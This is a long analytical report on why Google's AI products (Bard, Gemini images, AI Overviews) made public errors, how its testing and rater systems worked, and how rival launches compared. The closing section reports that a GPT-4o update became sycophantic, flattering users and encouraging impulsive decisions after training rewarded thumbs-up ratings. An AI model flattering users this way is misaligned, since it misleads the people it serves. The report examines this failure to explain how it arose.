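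AI Overviews came out 11 weeks after the memo, and by May Search had its own AI problem. Raghavan had stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search, and he had recommended relying on Search for current events and other sensitive topics, where different systems provided "fresh, high-quality information". The new processes may therefore have started with the Gemini app, but Pichai had written that accurate and unbiased information "has to be our approach for all our products".

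Google took longer over the image generator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February that pictures of people could return within a few weeks, but they took six months. In August 2024 Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early, English-only version for paying users, using a newer model, Imagen 3. The company said it had made technical improvements and had better test sets, more red-teaming and clear product principles. It still did not allow realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* later reported that the feature had begun to reach free users.

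The six-month delay shows that Google was willing to keep a popular feature offline while it worked on it. But Google had less to lose than it would have by taking AI Overviews offline, because few people choose a chatbot only for its pictures of people. Google restricted AI Overviews after the glue and rocks answers but did not withdraw them.

### How Google assigned its launch reviews

Google says that experienced engineers and data scientists, along with legal and privacy experts, review the test results for every proposed change to Search. It says it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people.

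In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former high-level employee described a much looser system for checking products against Google's AI principles. Staff submitted cases through CHAOS (Case Assessment and Operation Sync), an online form with no automatic alerts. A review had no deadline unless someone specified that a launch was coming, and a case could go to someone who was away from work. Many reviewers had no background in AI or other technical work and, the former employee said, "don't understand how [the products] fundamentally work".

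Teams could also refuse when reviewers asked them to test a product. The generative AI and fairness teams worked under different leaders and were not required to cooperate. The source added that, after a reorganisation, the risk assessment covered the risk a model posed to Google's business instead of how it might affect users. Employees who wanted a promotion had to launch products, which gave them a reason to hurry.

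Google replied that these were "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and that they misrepresented how it launches AI products. It did not address the form, the missing deadlines or the refused tests individually.

The account is detailed, but it comes from one anonymous person, and Fox Business cited no supporting documents. Part of it concerns the overruled evaluation of Bard in 2023, so that part is weak evidence about the image generator a year later. The claim that teams could refuse tests is the most believable part, because two other employees had told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews were voluntary.

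Google had tuned the image generator specifically to show a range of people, which makes the source's claim that the company no longer cared about fairness harder to accept. It seems more likely that the product team worked on fairness without enough help from the specialists. That would explain why nobody thought of the cases where the generator shouldn't show a range of people, but no published evidence confirms this explanation.

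The Information, which spoke to several people who had worked on the Bard team, reported that managers asked for "Bard speed", which meant that legal reviews could start and end in a day and that a feature that once took three months took a week. Some of those people found the change invigorating. A one-day review leaves little room for a test that takes a week, such as a large trial with raters, though it is not necessarily careless, since much of a long review may be waiting time.

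### The people who checked the answers

Google's contractors also employ raters to judge answers from its chatbots. In July 2023 Bloomberg interviewed some of them and obtained internal training documents. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had three minutes to judge an answer. Their instructions were to use their "current knowledge or quick web search", and they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine.

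The raters spoke anonymously, but the documents make their account much stronger than the one about launch reviews. Google's instructions did not require raters to check the facts thoroughly, even though some of the questions were about medicine.

Another task in the documents came close to testing grounding. Raters received a question, the model's answer, and some AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned in the instructions that such text may "misrepresent the information" or add details missing from the evidence. So by the summer of 2023, Google was already telling raters to expect the kind of error behind the Obama answer, in which a model contradicts its source.

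Google would have to check 3 million queries to have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one query in a million. At three minutes per answer, that would take 150,000 hours and cost $2.1 million in wages at $14 an hour. Google could easily afford this once, but doing it for all 4,781 launches in 2023 would have cost about $10 billion. A rater in a hurry might also fail to recognise the fault.

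In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, a company that supplies raters for Gemini. Raters could previously skip questions far outside their expertise, such as a difficult coding or mathematics problem. Under new instructions, they could no longer skip such questions and had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the knowledge. One rater objected that skipping had made the ratings more accurate, because a better-qualified person could take the question.

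Google answered that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. This is a reasonable defence if Google separates ratings for accuracy from those for presentation, since a person without medical training can tell whether a list is easy to read. But if a well-presented wrong answer gets a good overall score, the measurement is misleading. Google did not explain what it does with the notes. TechCrunch saw the new instructions and a Google spokesperson defended their wording, so their existence is not in doubt.

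By May 2025 some GlobalLogic workers were trying to form a union. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that the company had about 1,400 raters working for Google, down from 1,800 in January after layoffs. General raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more. Content moderators had to be right 97 percent of the time but could no longer ask one another many questions.

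The workers who spoke to Fraizer had a stake in the dispute, and two had lost their jobs. But several gave their names, and Fraizer heard a recording of one staff meeting. Google replied that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was responsible for the working conditions. That reply did not address whether isolated and worried raters give reliable judgements.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

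In its reply about the GlobalLogic raters, Google pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week in December 2024. It measures whether a model's answers agree with the material the model is given and are detailed enough to be useful. Such a test could catch errors like the Obama answer, but not the glue answer, because that one matched its source.

Google also changed how it trains the model behind AI Mode. Google says it worked with Google DeepMind researchers on reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer and gradually learns to produce answers that score higher. The scoring rewards accurate and supported statements and encourages the model to look up additional facts in sources such as the Knowledge Graph.

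This training addresses the cause of many ungrounded answers more directly than blocking queries does, but its success depends on the scoring. If the scoring program misses subtle contradictions, the training won't discourage them, and the model may learn to make vaguer claims because they are easier to support. The Oumi analysis found that by February 2026 AI Overviews had become less well supported, but Google described the training only for AI Mode, so this does not show that the training failed.

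Big Technology wrote in late 2025 that Google was making fewer mistakes while working faster, and that it had not had an embarrassment like the rocks answer that year. People inside the company credited Pichai's memo and his reorganisation. They may be right, but they are not neutral judges, and AI Overviews still explained invented sayings in April and got the current year wrong in May. These answers were less dangerous than the advice to eat rocks, and the public may also have been less surprised by them by then.

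*Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, August 2026) describes a way to test a model without revealing the questions to its developer. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behind a cryptographic barrier that also kept the model's internal numbers secret from the testers. Secret questions matter because a public test may be in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more accurate. The trial used a small, older model, so it mainly demonstrates the method.

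Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limitations. TechCrunch reported in April that Google was shipping Gemini models faster than their safety reports. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, replied that the release was experimental, that Google had already done safety tests and red-teaming, and that the card would follow. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, had no card either. Google published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the release, and some experts told TechCrunch it had too little detail.

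The report's delay matters because people were using the model before outside experts could examine Google's evidence that it was safe. Google may still have run the tests. An earlier report would probably not have prevented a wrong answer in Search, because such reports mostly cover risks like help with cyberattacks.

### Which check would have caught each failure?

The answers in the last column are based on what Google, its employees and the courts have made public. In several cases Google had a suitable test method but did not apply it widely enough, or launched anyway despite the result.

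| Failure | Check that would probably have caught it | Did Google have this check? |
|---|---|---|
| Bard's telescope error, February 2023 | Searching for the claim before publishing the advertisement | No sign of one |
| Bard's dangerous advice on diving, March 2023 | A trial by employees | Yes. It found the problem, and Google released Bard anyway |
| "Hands-on with Gemini", December 2023 | Comparing the finished video with the real prompts | Google had the prompts, but it has not described such a review |
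| False historical pictures, February 2024 | A list of prompts for which variety would be wrong | Apparently not. Google improved its test sets afterwards |
| Eating rocks, May 2024 | Red-teaming with absurd questions and satirical headlines | Google did red-teaming, but whether it included satire is unknown |
| Glue on pizza, May 2024 | A rater looking up who gave the advice | Yes, but only for queries in a sample |
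| Obama's religion, May 2024 | Comparing the answer with its sources | Bard's raters did similar work, but there is no sign that Google checked every AI Overview |
| Invented sayings, April 2025 | Red-teaming with made-up phrases | Google had improved its detection of nonsensical queries, but it missed these |
| "Is it 2025?", May 2025 | Asking simple questions about the date every day | Unknown |
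| False accusations against the Munich publishers, January 2026 | Comparing the answer with the linked pages | Google could have done this, but the court found that it had not, even after complaints |

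## What reasons has Google given for releasing early, and do they hold up?

Some of the checks that could have caught these failures would have delayed a launch. Google's executives have argued that waiting also has drawbacks, and that labels and warnings protect people in the meantime.

### Calling it an experiment

Google opened Bard as an experiment with a waiting list, so its first users had asked for something unfinished and accepted that it might go wrong. Earlier that month, Pichai had told staff that it was "important to acknowledge that it's experimental", according to Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*. On the day Bard opened, he warned staff in a memo that "things will go wrong", Prakash (2023) reported.

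Employees told Bloomberg of a less generous motive, saying Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Both motives could be real, because an honest warning also limits the damage to the company if the product fails. The label may also have made Bard easier to approve inside Google. Gennai said the senior leaders who let it go ahead had agreed to a "limited experimental launch".

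The label suited Bard best while Bard was separate from Search. At the staff meeting in March 2023, Krawczyk said that "Bard is not search" and added that for search-like tasks "we already have a product for that". Liz Reid, then a vice president of engineering for Search, agreed that Bard was "really separate from search". Elias thought this looked like a change of strategy, because Google had written in February that it would bring its latest AI into its products, "starting with Search".

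Fourteen months after the meeting, Google put generated answers at the top of Search, which made the argument much weaker. In the help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google calls them "a core Google Search feature" and tells users they can't turn them off. Someone who wants only links has to choose the "Web" filter after searching. Xu and colleagues point out that people choose to open a chatbot but meet AI Overviews by default, and may not realise that software wrote them. They offer no survey to support the last point, but the experiment defence fails even if everyone recognises the text as AI, because a person who types a question into an established search engine hasn't volunteered to test anything.

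### Learning from mass use

After AI Overviews gave the glue and rocks answers, Reid defended it by writing that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". She had a point, since tests on random samples usually miss very rare faults. Some faults also appear only once a product is popular. Reid mentioned nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and fraudsters have little reason to plant false claims for AI Overviews to repeat until many people use it. Pichai had made a broader claim about Bard in 2023, telling staff that such products get better the more people use them.

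Bard is a poor example of a product that needed a public release to reveal its faults. Pichai wrote that "user feedback is critical to improving the product", but 80,000 employees had already helped to test it, according to *Google CEO tells employees that 80,000 of them helped test Bard AI* (2023). If each had asked only ten questions, a fault affecting one answer in 10,000 would have turned up about 80 times. Employees did report dangerous advice about diving and landing a plane, so Google didn't need the public to discover that problem.

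Releasing AI Overviews to fewer people could have delayed Google's discovery of false answers, but fewer people would have seen each one while Google fixed it. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who see a particular false answer reports it. On average, about 10,000 people will see it before the first report, however wide the release. If the answer appears 10,000 times a day in a full release, the first report takes about a day. In a release to 1 percent of users, the answer appears 100 times a day and the first report takes about 100 days. If Google then needs a week to fix the fault, another 70,000 people see the answer in the full release, compared with 700 in the limited one.

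On these assumptions, a wide release gives Google the same information sooner than a small trial would, but misleads more people while engineers work on the fix. Google gets most of the benefit, while the people it misleads suffer most of the harm. A wide release can also harm people who aren't using the product, such as the Munich publishers whom an AI Overview accused of fraud. A company could learn quickly from a small trial by paying more people to read the answers.

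Users also notice some errors much more readily than others. Google asks people to click a thumbs-down button if something looks wrong. Almost everyone can see that glue doesn't belong on pizza, but most patients wouldn't notice a false normal range for a liver test. The Guardian reported on such health answers in January 2026, 20 months after the American launch, with the help of specialists who recognised the mistakes. Those answers may have been more recent than the launch, but mass use had not led Google to remove them. For errors of this kind, Google could learn more from a few doctors reading several hundred answers than from millions of ordinary users.

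Google has since shown that it can release a major model in stages. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It set no date for a public release (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). Thirteen days later it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The choice of partners suggests that Google was more worried about hacking than wrong answers. Still, it delayed the wider release while under pressure to catch up with its rivals.

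### Do warnings change what people believe?

Google's help page tells users that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises them to check important information in more than one place, click the links and ask the question in several ways. This is good advice, but few people click the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1 percent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the overview's sources.

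Many people may never see the warning either. Gregory found that Google's medical disclaimer did not appear with the first part of an AI Overview. Readers had to click "Show more" and scroll to the very end to find it, in smaller, lighter type. Google did not dispute this, but a spokesperson replied that the answers themselves often recommend seeing a doctor. That is a fair point, because readers are more likely to notice advice in the main text than a note at the end. Tom Bishop, of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, wanted the disclaimer at the top, in the same size of type as the rest.

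Moving it there might not help much. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI. Of the measures they considered, general warnings that a system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not weaken the influence of specific false claims.

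A warning can also make people reject good answers. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people to solve logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw good or bad advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. One group also saw a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice, and two other groups got different aids. All three aids reduced reliance on bad advice, but they tended to reduce reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions.

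The trade-off arises because a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose 9 of 100 answers are false and a warning makes someone reject a random fifth of the answers. That person avoids about 2 false answers and loses about 18 true ones. The participants in the experiment had worked out their own answer first. Someone searching Google usually hasn't, so they have less to compare an AI Overview with.

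Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from real AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some participants also saw Google's own explanation of how the feature works, which covers its pros and cons but adds that high-quality web results "significantly mitigate" hallucination. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

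Li and Aral also found that people trusted the same text less when told that AI had written it than when it was presented as an ordinary search result. A clear "AI" label therefore seems to make readers somewhat more careful. But the experiment measured trust in a passage, not whether people noticed mistakes, and most of its topics were policy questions such as gun control.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where a system tended to fail. Google could, for example, note beside an answer about blood tests that normal ranges differ between laboratories. It could also highlight the phrases a model is unsure about. In Li and Aral's experiment, this reduced trust, even when other highlights marked phrases the model was confident about. A company that wants people to use its answers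 has little commercial reason to add such highlights.

Google has argued in court that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. These experiments give that argument little support, though they tested general reading and decision-making rather than reactions to defamatory answers.

### Are people more satisfied with AI Overviews?

Google's most positive argument is that people like AI Overviews. Reid wrote in May 2024 that users were more satisfied with their results, and Google says in its guide that they also search more. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) repeated both claims and added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" to websites, meaning visits in which people don't quickly return to the results. She gave no figures for these claims. People who use AI Overviews a lot may have searched more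 to begin with, so comparing them with others cannot show what effect the feature had.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in desktop Chrome and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google's appearance unchanged for 396 people, removed every AI Overview and closed the gap for 374, and sent every search to AI Mode for 295.

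The main comparison is between the first two groups. AI Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42 percent of their searches.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per affected search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Affected searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per affected search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All searches per person in two weeks | 98 | 93 |
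| Ratings of satisfaction, quality and ease, out of 5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 |

AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38 percent and made searches 33 percent more likely to end without one. On searches that would not have had an AI Overview, the groups with and without the feature behaved almost identically, which is strong evidence that it caused the drop in clicks. Yet people were just as satisfied without it. More than 95 percent of both groups had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether they had.

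This study is the best public evidence on the question, and it counts against Google's claim of higher satisfaction. AI Overviews may still be useful, since people who get an answer with fewer clicks may save time, and an overall rating of Google after two weeks could miss a small benefit on some searches. The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, so people searching on phones might feel differently. The study is also still a preliminary draft.

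Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their margin of error is wide. Hiding AI Overviews could have led to anything from about 22 fewer searches per person to 12 more, so Google's claim that the feature makes people search more could still be right.

According to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid has also said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves. If so, the remaining visits should be longer on average. But in a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference between the groups in how often people left quickly or how long they stayed, so AI Overviews seem to have removed useful visits as well as brief ones.

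People in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings, between 2.9 and 3.2. Many had dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the average among everyone assigned to AI Mode would probably have been even lower. But the extension forced people to use AI Mode for every search, including those for which a list of links works better, so the ratings are weak evidence of what people who choose AI Mode think of it.

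Even if users were clearly more satisfied, Google might still have released the feature too early, because people can be happy with a wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing cars found search with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### Would rivals have won if Google had waited?

The competition argument is that Google lost ground by being cautious. It held back LaMDA until a much smaller company had won the public's attention with ChatGPT. People who get used to another company's chatbot may not come back, and that company can use their feedback and money to improve its product. If it is also less careful than Google, Google's restraint doesn't protect anyone. On this view, keeping up with competitors justified the risk of a few embarrassing answers.

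Reid gave another explanation for the slow start in an interview transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search*. She said Google had used language models in Search since before ChatGPT, but mostly behind the scenes, because their speed and quality were promising but not yet good enough for users. She also mentioned the trust people had developed in Search over the years. If she is right, Google's earlier caution was partly a sensible response to immature technology, and Bard's errors suggest that the technology was still immature in early 2023.

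Google recovered, and by 2025 it was "riding high", according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. But the article, from July 2026, reports that Google had fallen behind again, and quotes one employee saying "We're behind." Google's most powerful model in development was months late, and Gemini models were not among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic.

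The weakness was most obvious in software that writes code. Google's leaders were anxious in April about Anthropic's more popular coding tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026). A Google DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that the company had neglected coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, while it raced to defend Search from ChatGPT. If so, the hurry of 2023 protected Search at the expense of Google's coding tools. But this explanation comes from one anonymous person, and Google denies that low morale has held back its models. The company also said that more than 90 percent of people offered an AI job there accept.

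In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* still described Google as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills thought Gemini 4 could be "a huge catch-up". Axios had already noted that AI leads tend to be short, so Google's position in any one month is weak evidence about decisions it made three years earlier.

This history doesn't show whether releasing early helped Google, because nobody knows how the company would have done if it had waited six months in 2023. Google was doing well two years after it released Bard, but in between it also replaced LaMDA with Gemini, reorganised its teams and spent heavily on computing. The slump of 2026 doesn't prove that haste failed either, since the employee complained about priorities, not skipped tests.

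The competition argument is easier to test on particular mistakes, by asking how much time Google saved by not preventing each one. Fixing Bard's dangerous diving advice before release might have taken months, and Google could have lost users to ChatGPT in that time. But checking the telescope claim would have taken a few minutes, and Google could have written an accurate caption for the Gemini video as quickly as the one it used.

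## Did other companies' AI launches go any better?

Meta, Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI also had embarrassing AI launches, though none of them was in Google's position. Meta released its model before ChatGPT existed, Microsoft was ahead of Google in early 2023, Apple entered the race late, and OpenAI had started it. The rush to catch up with ChatGPT therefore may not explain Google's mistakes.

### Meta's model for scientists

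Meta put a language model called Galactica online on 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta promoted Galactica's ability to "summarize academic literature", solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles.

People who tried the public demonstration found that it produced plausible but false scientific text. False statements are more persuasive in the style of a journal article than in a chat, because readers associate that style with careful checking.

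Meta took the Galactica demonstration down on 17 November, its third day, but left the model's code available. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and added, "Happy?" (Stuff, 2022). He did not mention what Meta had tested before the release. Google later blamed users too, when Reid pointed to searches that seemed designed to produce errors. This defence was weaker for Galactica because, as Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* noted, Meta had encouraged everyone to try it.

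ChatGPT also made things up, but the public loved it. The difference is probably due partly to what each company had promised. Invented facts defeat the purpose of a tool meant to summarise research, while in a general chatbot they are only a nuisance.

### Microsoft's wrong figures

Microsoft presented its new Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. In the demonstration, Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president responsible for search, asked Bing for the main points of an earnings report from the clothing company Gap. Bing summarised it, then compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company.

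Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, compared Bing's numbers with the companies' own reports and published the results on 13 February. The table uses figures from his post, which the AI Incident Database archived as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023).

| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap's adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap's adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
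| Gap's adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap's forecast for annual sales | Growth in the low double digits | A mid-single-digit fall |
| Lululemon's gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon's operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon's earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing had found the right document and copied some of it correctly, including Gap's total sales. The 37.4 percent was Gap's gross margin before adjustment, which Bing mislabeled. The 5.9 percent did not appear in Gap's report. Grounding later failed in the same way in the Obama answer, where Google's system found suitable pages but misstated their contents.

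Brereton also found mistakes in Bing's shopping and travel advice. Bing listed noise and a short cord as drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner, and linked to an article that mentioned neither. The model in the article was cordless, but another version with the same name had a cord, so Bing may have confused the two, much as an AI Overview later confused the Munich publishers with another company. Bing also recommended a Mexico City nightclub as popular with young people, although Brereton could find no review of it from after 2016.

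Brereton described the demonstration as pre-recorded. If so, Microsoft could have checked its chosen answers before showing them, as Google could, but it missed more errors. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gordon that the company expected mistakes "during this preview period" and that feedback would help the models improve (*Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, 2023). Pichai made almost the same argument for Bard. Microsoft's statement did not explain how the company had checked the demonstration.

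The New York Times reported that about ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in several documents that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot because the chatbot sometimes gave untrue details. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its rules on responsible AI.

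In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and it laid off the rest in March 2023. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things they could fix later. His email reflects the mood at the company, but he sent it after the Bing demonstration, so it doesn't explain why nobody had checked Gap's figures. Natasha Crampton, the head of responsible AI, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She said experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and the company had linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate.

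### Why did investors punish only Google?

Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent on the day Reuters reported Bard's error. Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably when Brereton published a much longer list of Bing's errors, even though Popular Science's *Microsoft’s take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy* judged Bing's results as bad as Bard's or worse. Investors were evidently reacting to more than wrong answers.

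Google had much more to lose from a flawed chatbot than Microsoft did. Alphabet depended on search advertising, so Google's mistakes suggested that the market leader might be unable to defend its main business. Microsoft earned most of its money from software and cloud computing, and Bing had such a small share of the search market that even a flawed chatbot could win it some users.

Timing helped Microsoft too. Investors learned of Bard's mistake just before Google's event in Paris, when they were comparing the two companies' plans. Brereton's post came six days after Microsoft's event, when many people had already decided that Microsoft was winning. He complained that people still accepted the story of Google "rushing to catch up to Bing and making mistakes" only because nobody had examined Bing.

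Bard's mistake was also easier to understand. An astronomer could correct it in one sentence, while finding Bing's errors required comparing two financial reports line by line. Although investors read such reports for a living, the wrong figures went unnoticed for days.

These explanations overlap, and two events are too few to show how much each explanation mattered. The comparison supports the view that Alphabet's share price fell mostly because of its competitive position. It also means a company's share price is a poor measure of how bad its errors were.

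### Apple's false news alerts

In 2024 Apple added a feature to its newest iPhones that used a language model to condense notifications from other apps. In December the BBC complained after some readers received a false summary of its news, which said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself.

Other alerts under the BBC's logo announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Users also reported false summaries of articles from Sky News, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

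Apple did not reply to the BBC until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics considered this inadequate. Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025). It kept them for other apps but put them in italics.

Apple's false news alerts were harder to recognise than a bad AI Overview because they looked like messages from the news organisations, whereas an AI Overview appears on a Google page. Readers who trusted the BBC had no reason to doubt the alerts, so the errors could damage the BBC's reputation even though it had not written them.

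Before the launch, Apple had published some details of its testing. Graders scored 750 summaries for each use, such as emails or notifications, on five qualities (Apple, 2024). A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and as poor if it was poor on any. Apple acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance", which understates what happened to the BBC's headlines.

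The test's 750 summaries, like Google's samples of queries, were too few to find rare mistakes reliably. They had about an even chance of including a fault that affects one summary in 1,000, and a 7 percent chance of including one that affects one in 10,000. iPhones receive so many notifications that even the rarer fault would soon reach many people.

Apple also tested the summaries with prompts designed to cause trouble, and reported that in more than 99 percent of cases the software did not "amplify sensitive content". Like Google's figure for policy violations, this figure does not measure accuracy. The summary about the darts final, for example, was false but did not make anything more sensitive.

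### Siri features that Apple advertised too early

Apple had a second problem, with its voice assistant Siri. At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version that could use a person's own information, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks in several apps. It advertised these features with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September without them. In March 2025, Apple admitted the features would be late.

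This resembles the "Hands-on with Gemini" case, and Apple's executives defended themselves much as Sissie Hsiao had. Craig Federighi, the head of software, said in June 2025 that Apple had filmed "real working software, with a real large language model", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), he said the first version had not reached the quality customers expected. Both statements can be true, because software can work during filming and still fail too often for everyday use, but buyers needed to know whether it would work on their phones.

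Apple held the features back when they weren't good enough, which Google had not done with Bard. Apple's mistake was to sell phones by promoting software it had not finished.

The National Advertising Division, which had earlier examined the Gemini video, went further with Apple than it had with Google. Apple had placed the words "Available Now" on its website above a list of AI features, some of which arrived months after the iPhone 16. The division found that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it and that the footnotes were not clear enough, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025). Apple disagreed but said it would follow the recommendations.

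This finding did not cover Siri. Apple withdrew its Siri video and changed its advertising during the inquiry, so the division never reviewed the Siri claims, just as it never ruled on Google's video. Some news reports wrongly applied the finding to Siri. An AFP article published by CTV News, for example, reported that the division had concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was available.

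Apple has since agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers, without admitting wrongdoing. Peter Landsheft filed the case in March 2025, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that people have until 21 December to claim and that a final hearing is set for 24 February 2027. The basic payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people claim.

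The buyers' lawyers, citing experts on their side, put the overpayment at $61.06 per phone. For about 37 million eligible phones, that would total roughly $2.3 billion, nine times the settlement. No court has tested the estimate.

Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service have brought a separate case over losses they blame on the delay. Apple asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss it, calling the link between fraud and the temporary fall in its shares "a massive and unsupported leap", according to AppleInsider (2026). The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* describes this case as the greater risk, because it could force Apple to disclose what its executives knew about Siri when the advertisements ran.

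Google faced much milder consequences in the advertising inquiry over the Gemini video. One likely reason is that Apple's customers had paid for a phone, which makes a financial loss easier to argue, while someone impressed by Google's video could try Bard for free.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 had more to do with the model's behaviour than with factual errors. An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides praising users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

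OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, as Google does for AI Mode, and scores each answer by combining several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

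For example (the numbers are invented), an honest answer might score 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one might score 6 and 9.

| Weight of main signal and users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

With the first set of weights, training favours honesty. With the second, it favours flattery, although neither answer has changed.

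Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically named sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for it, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

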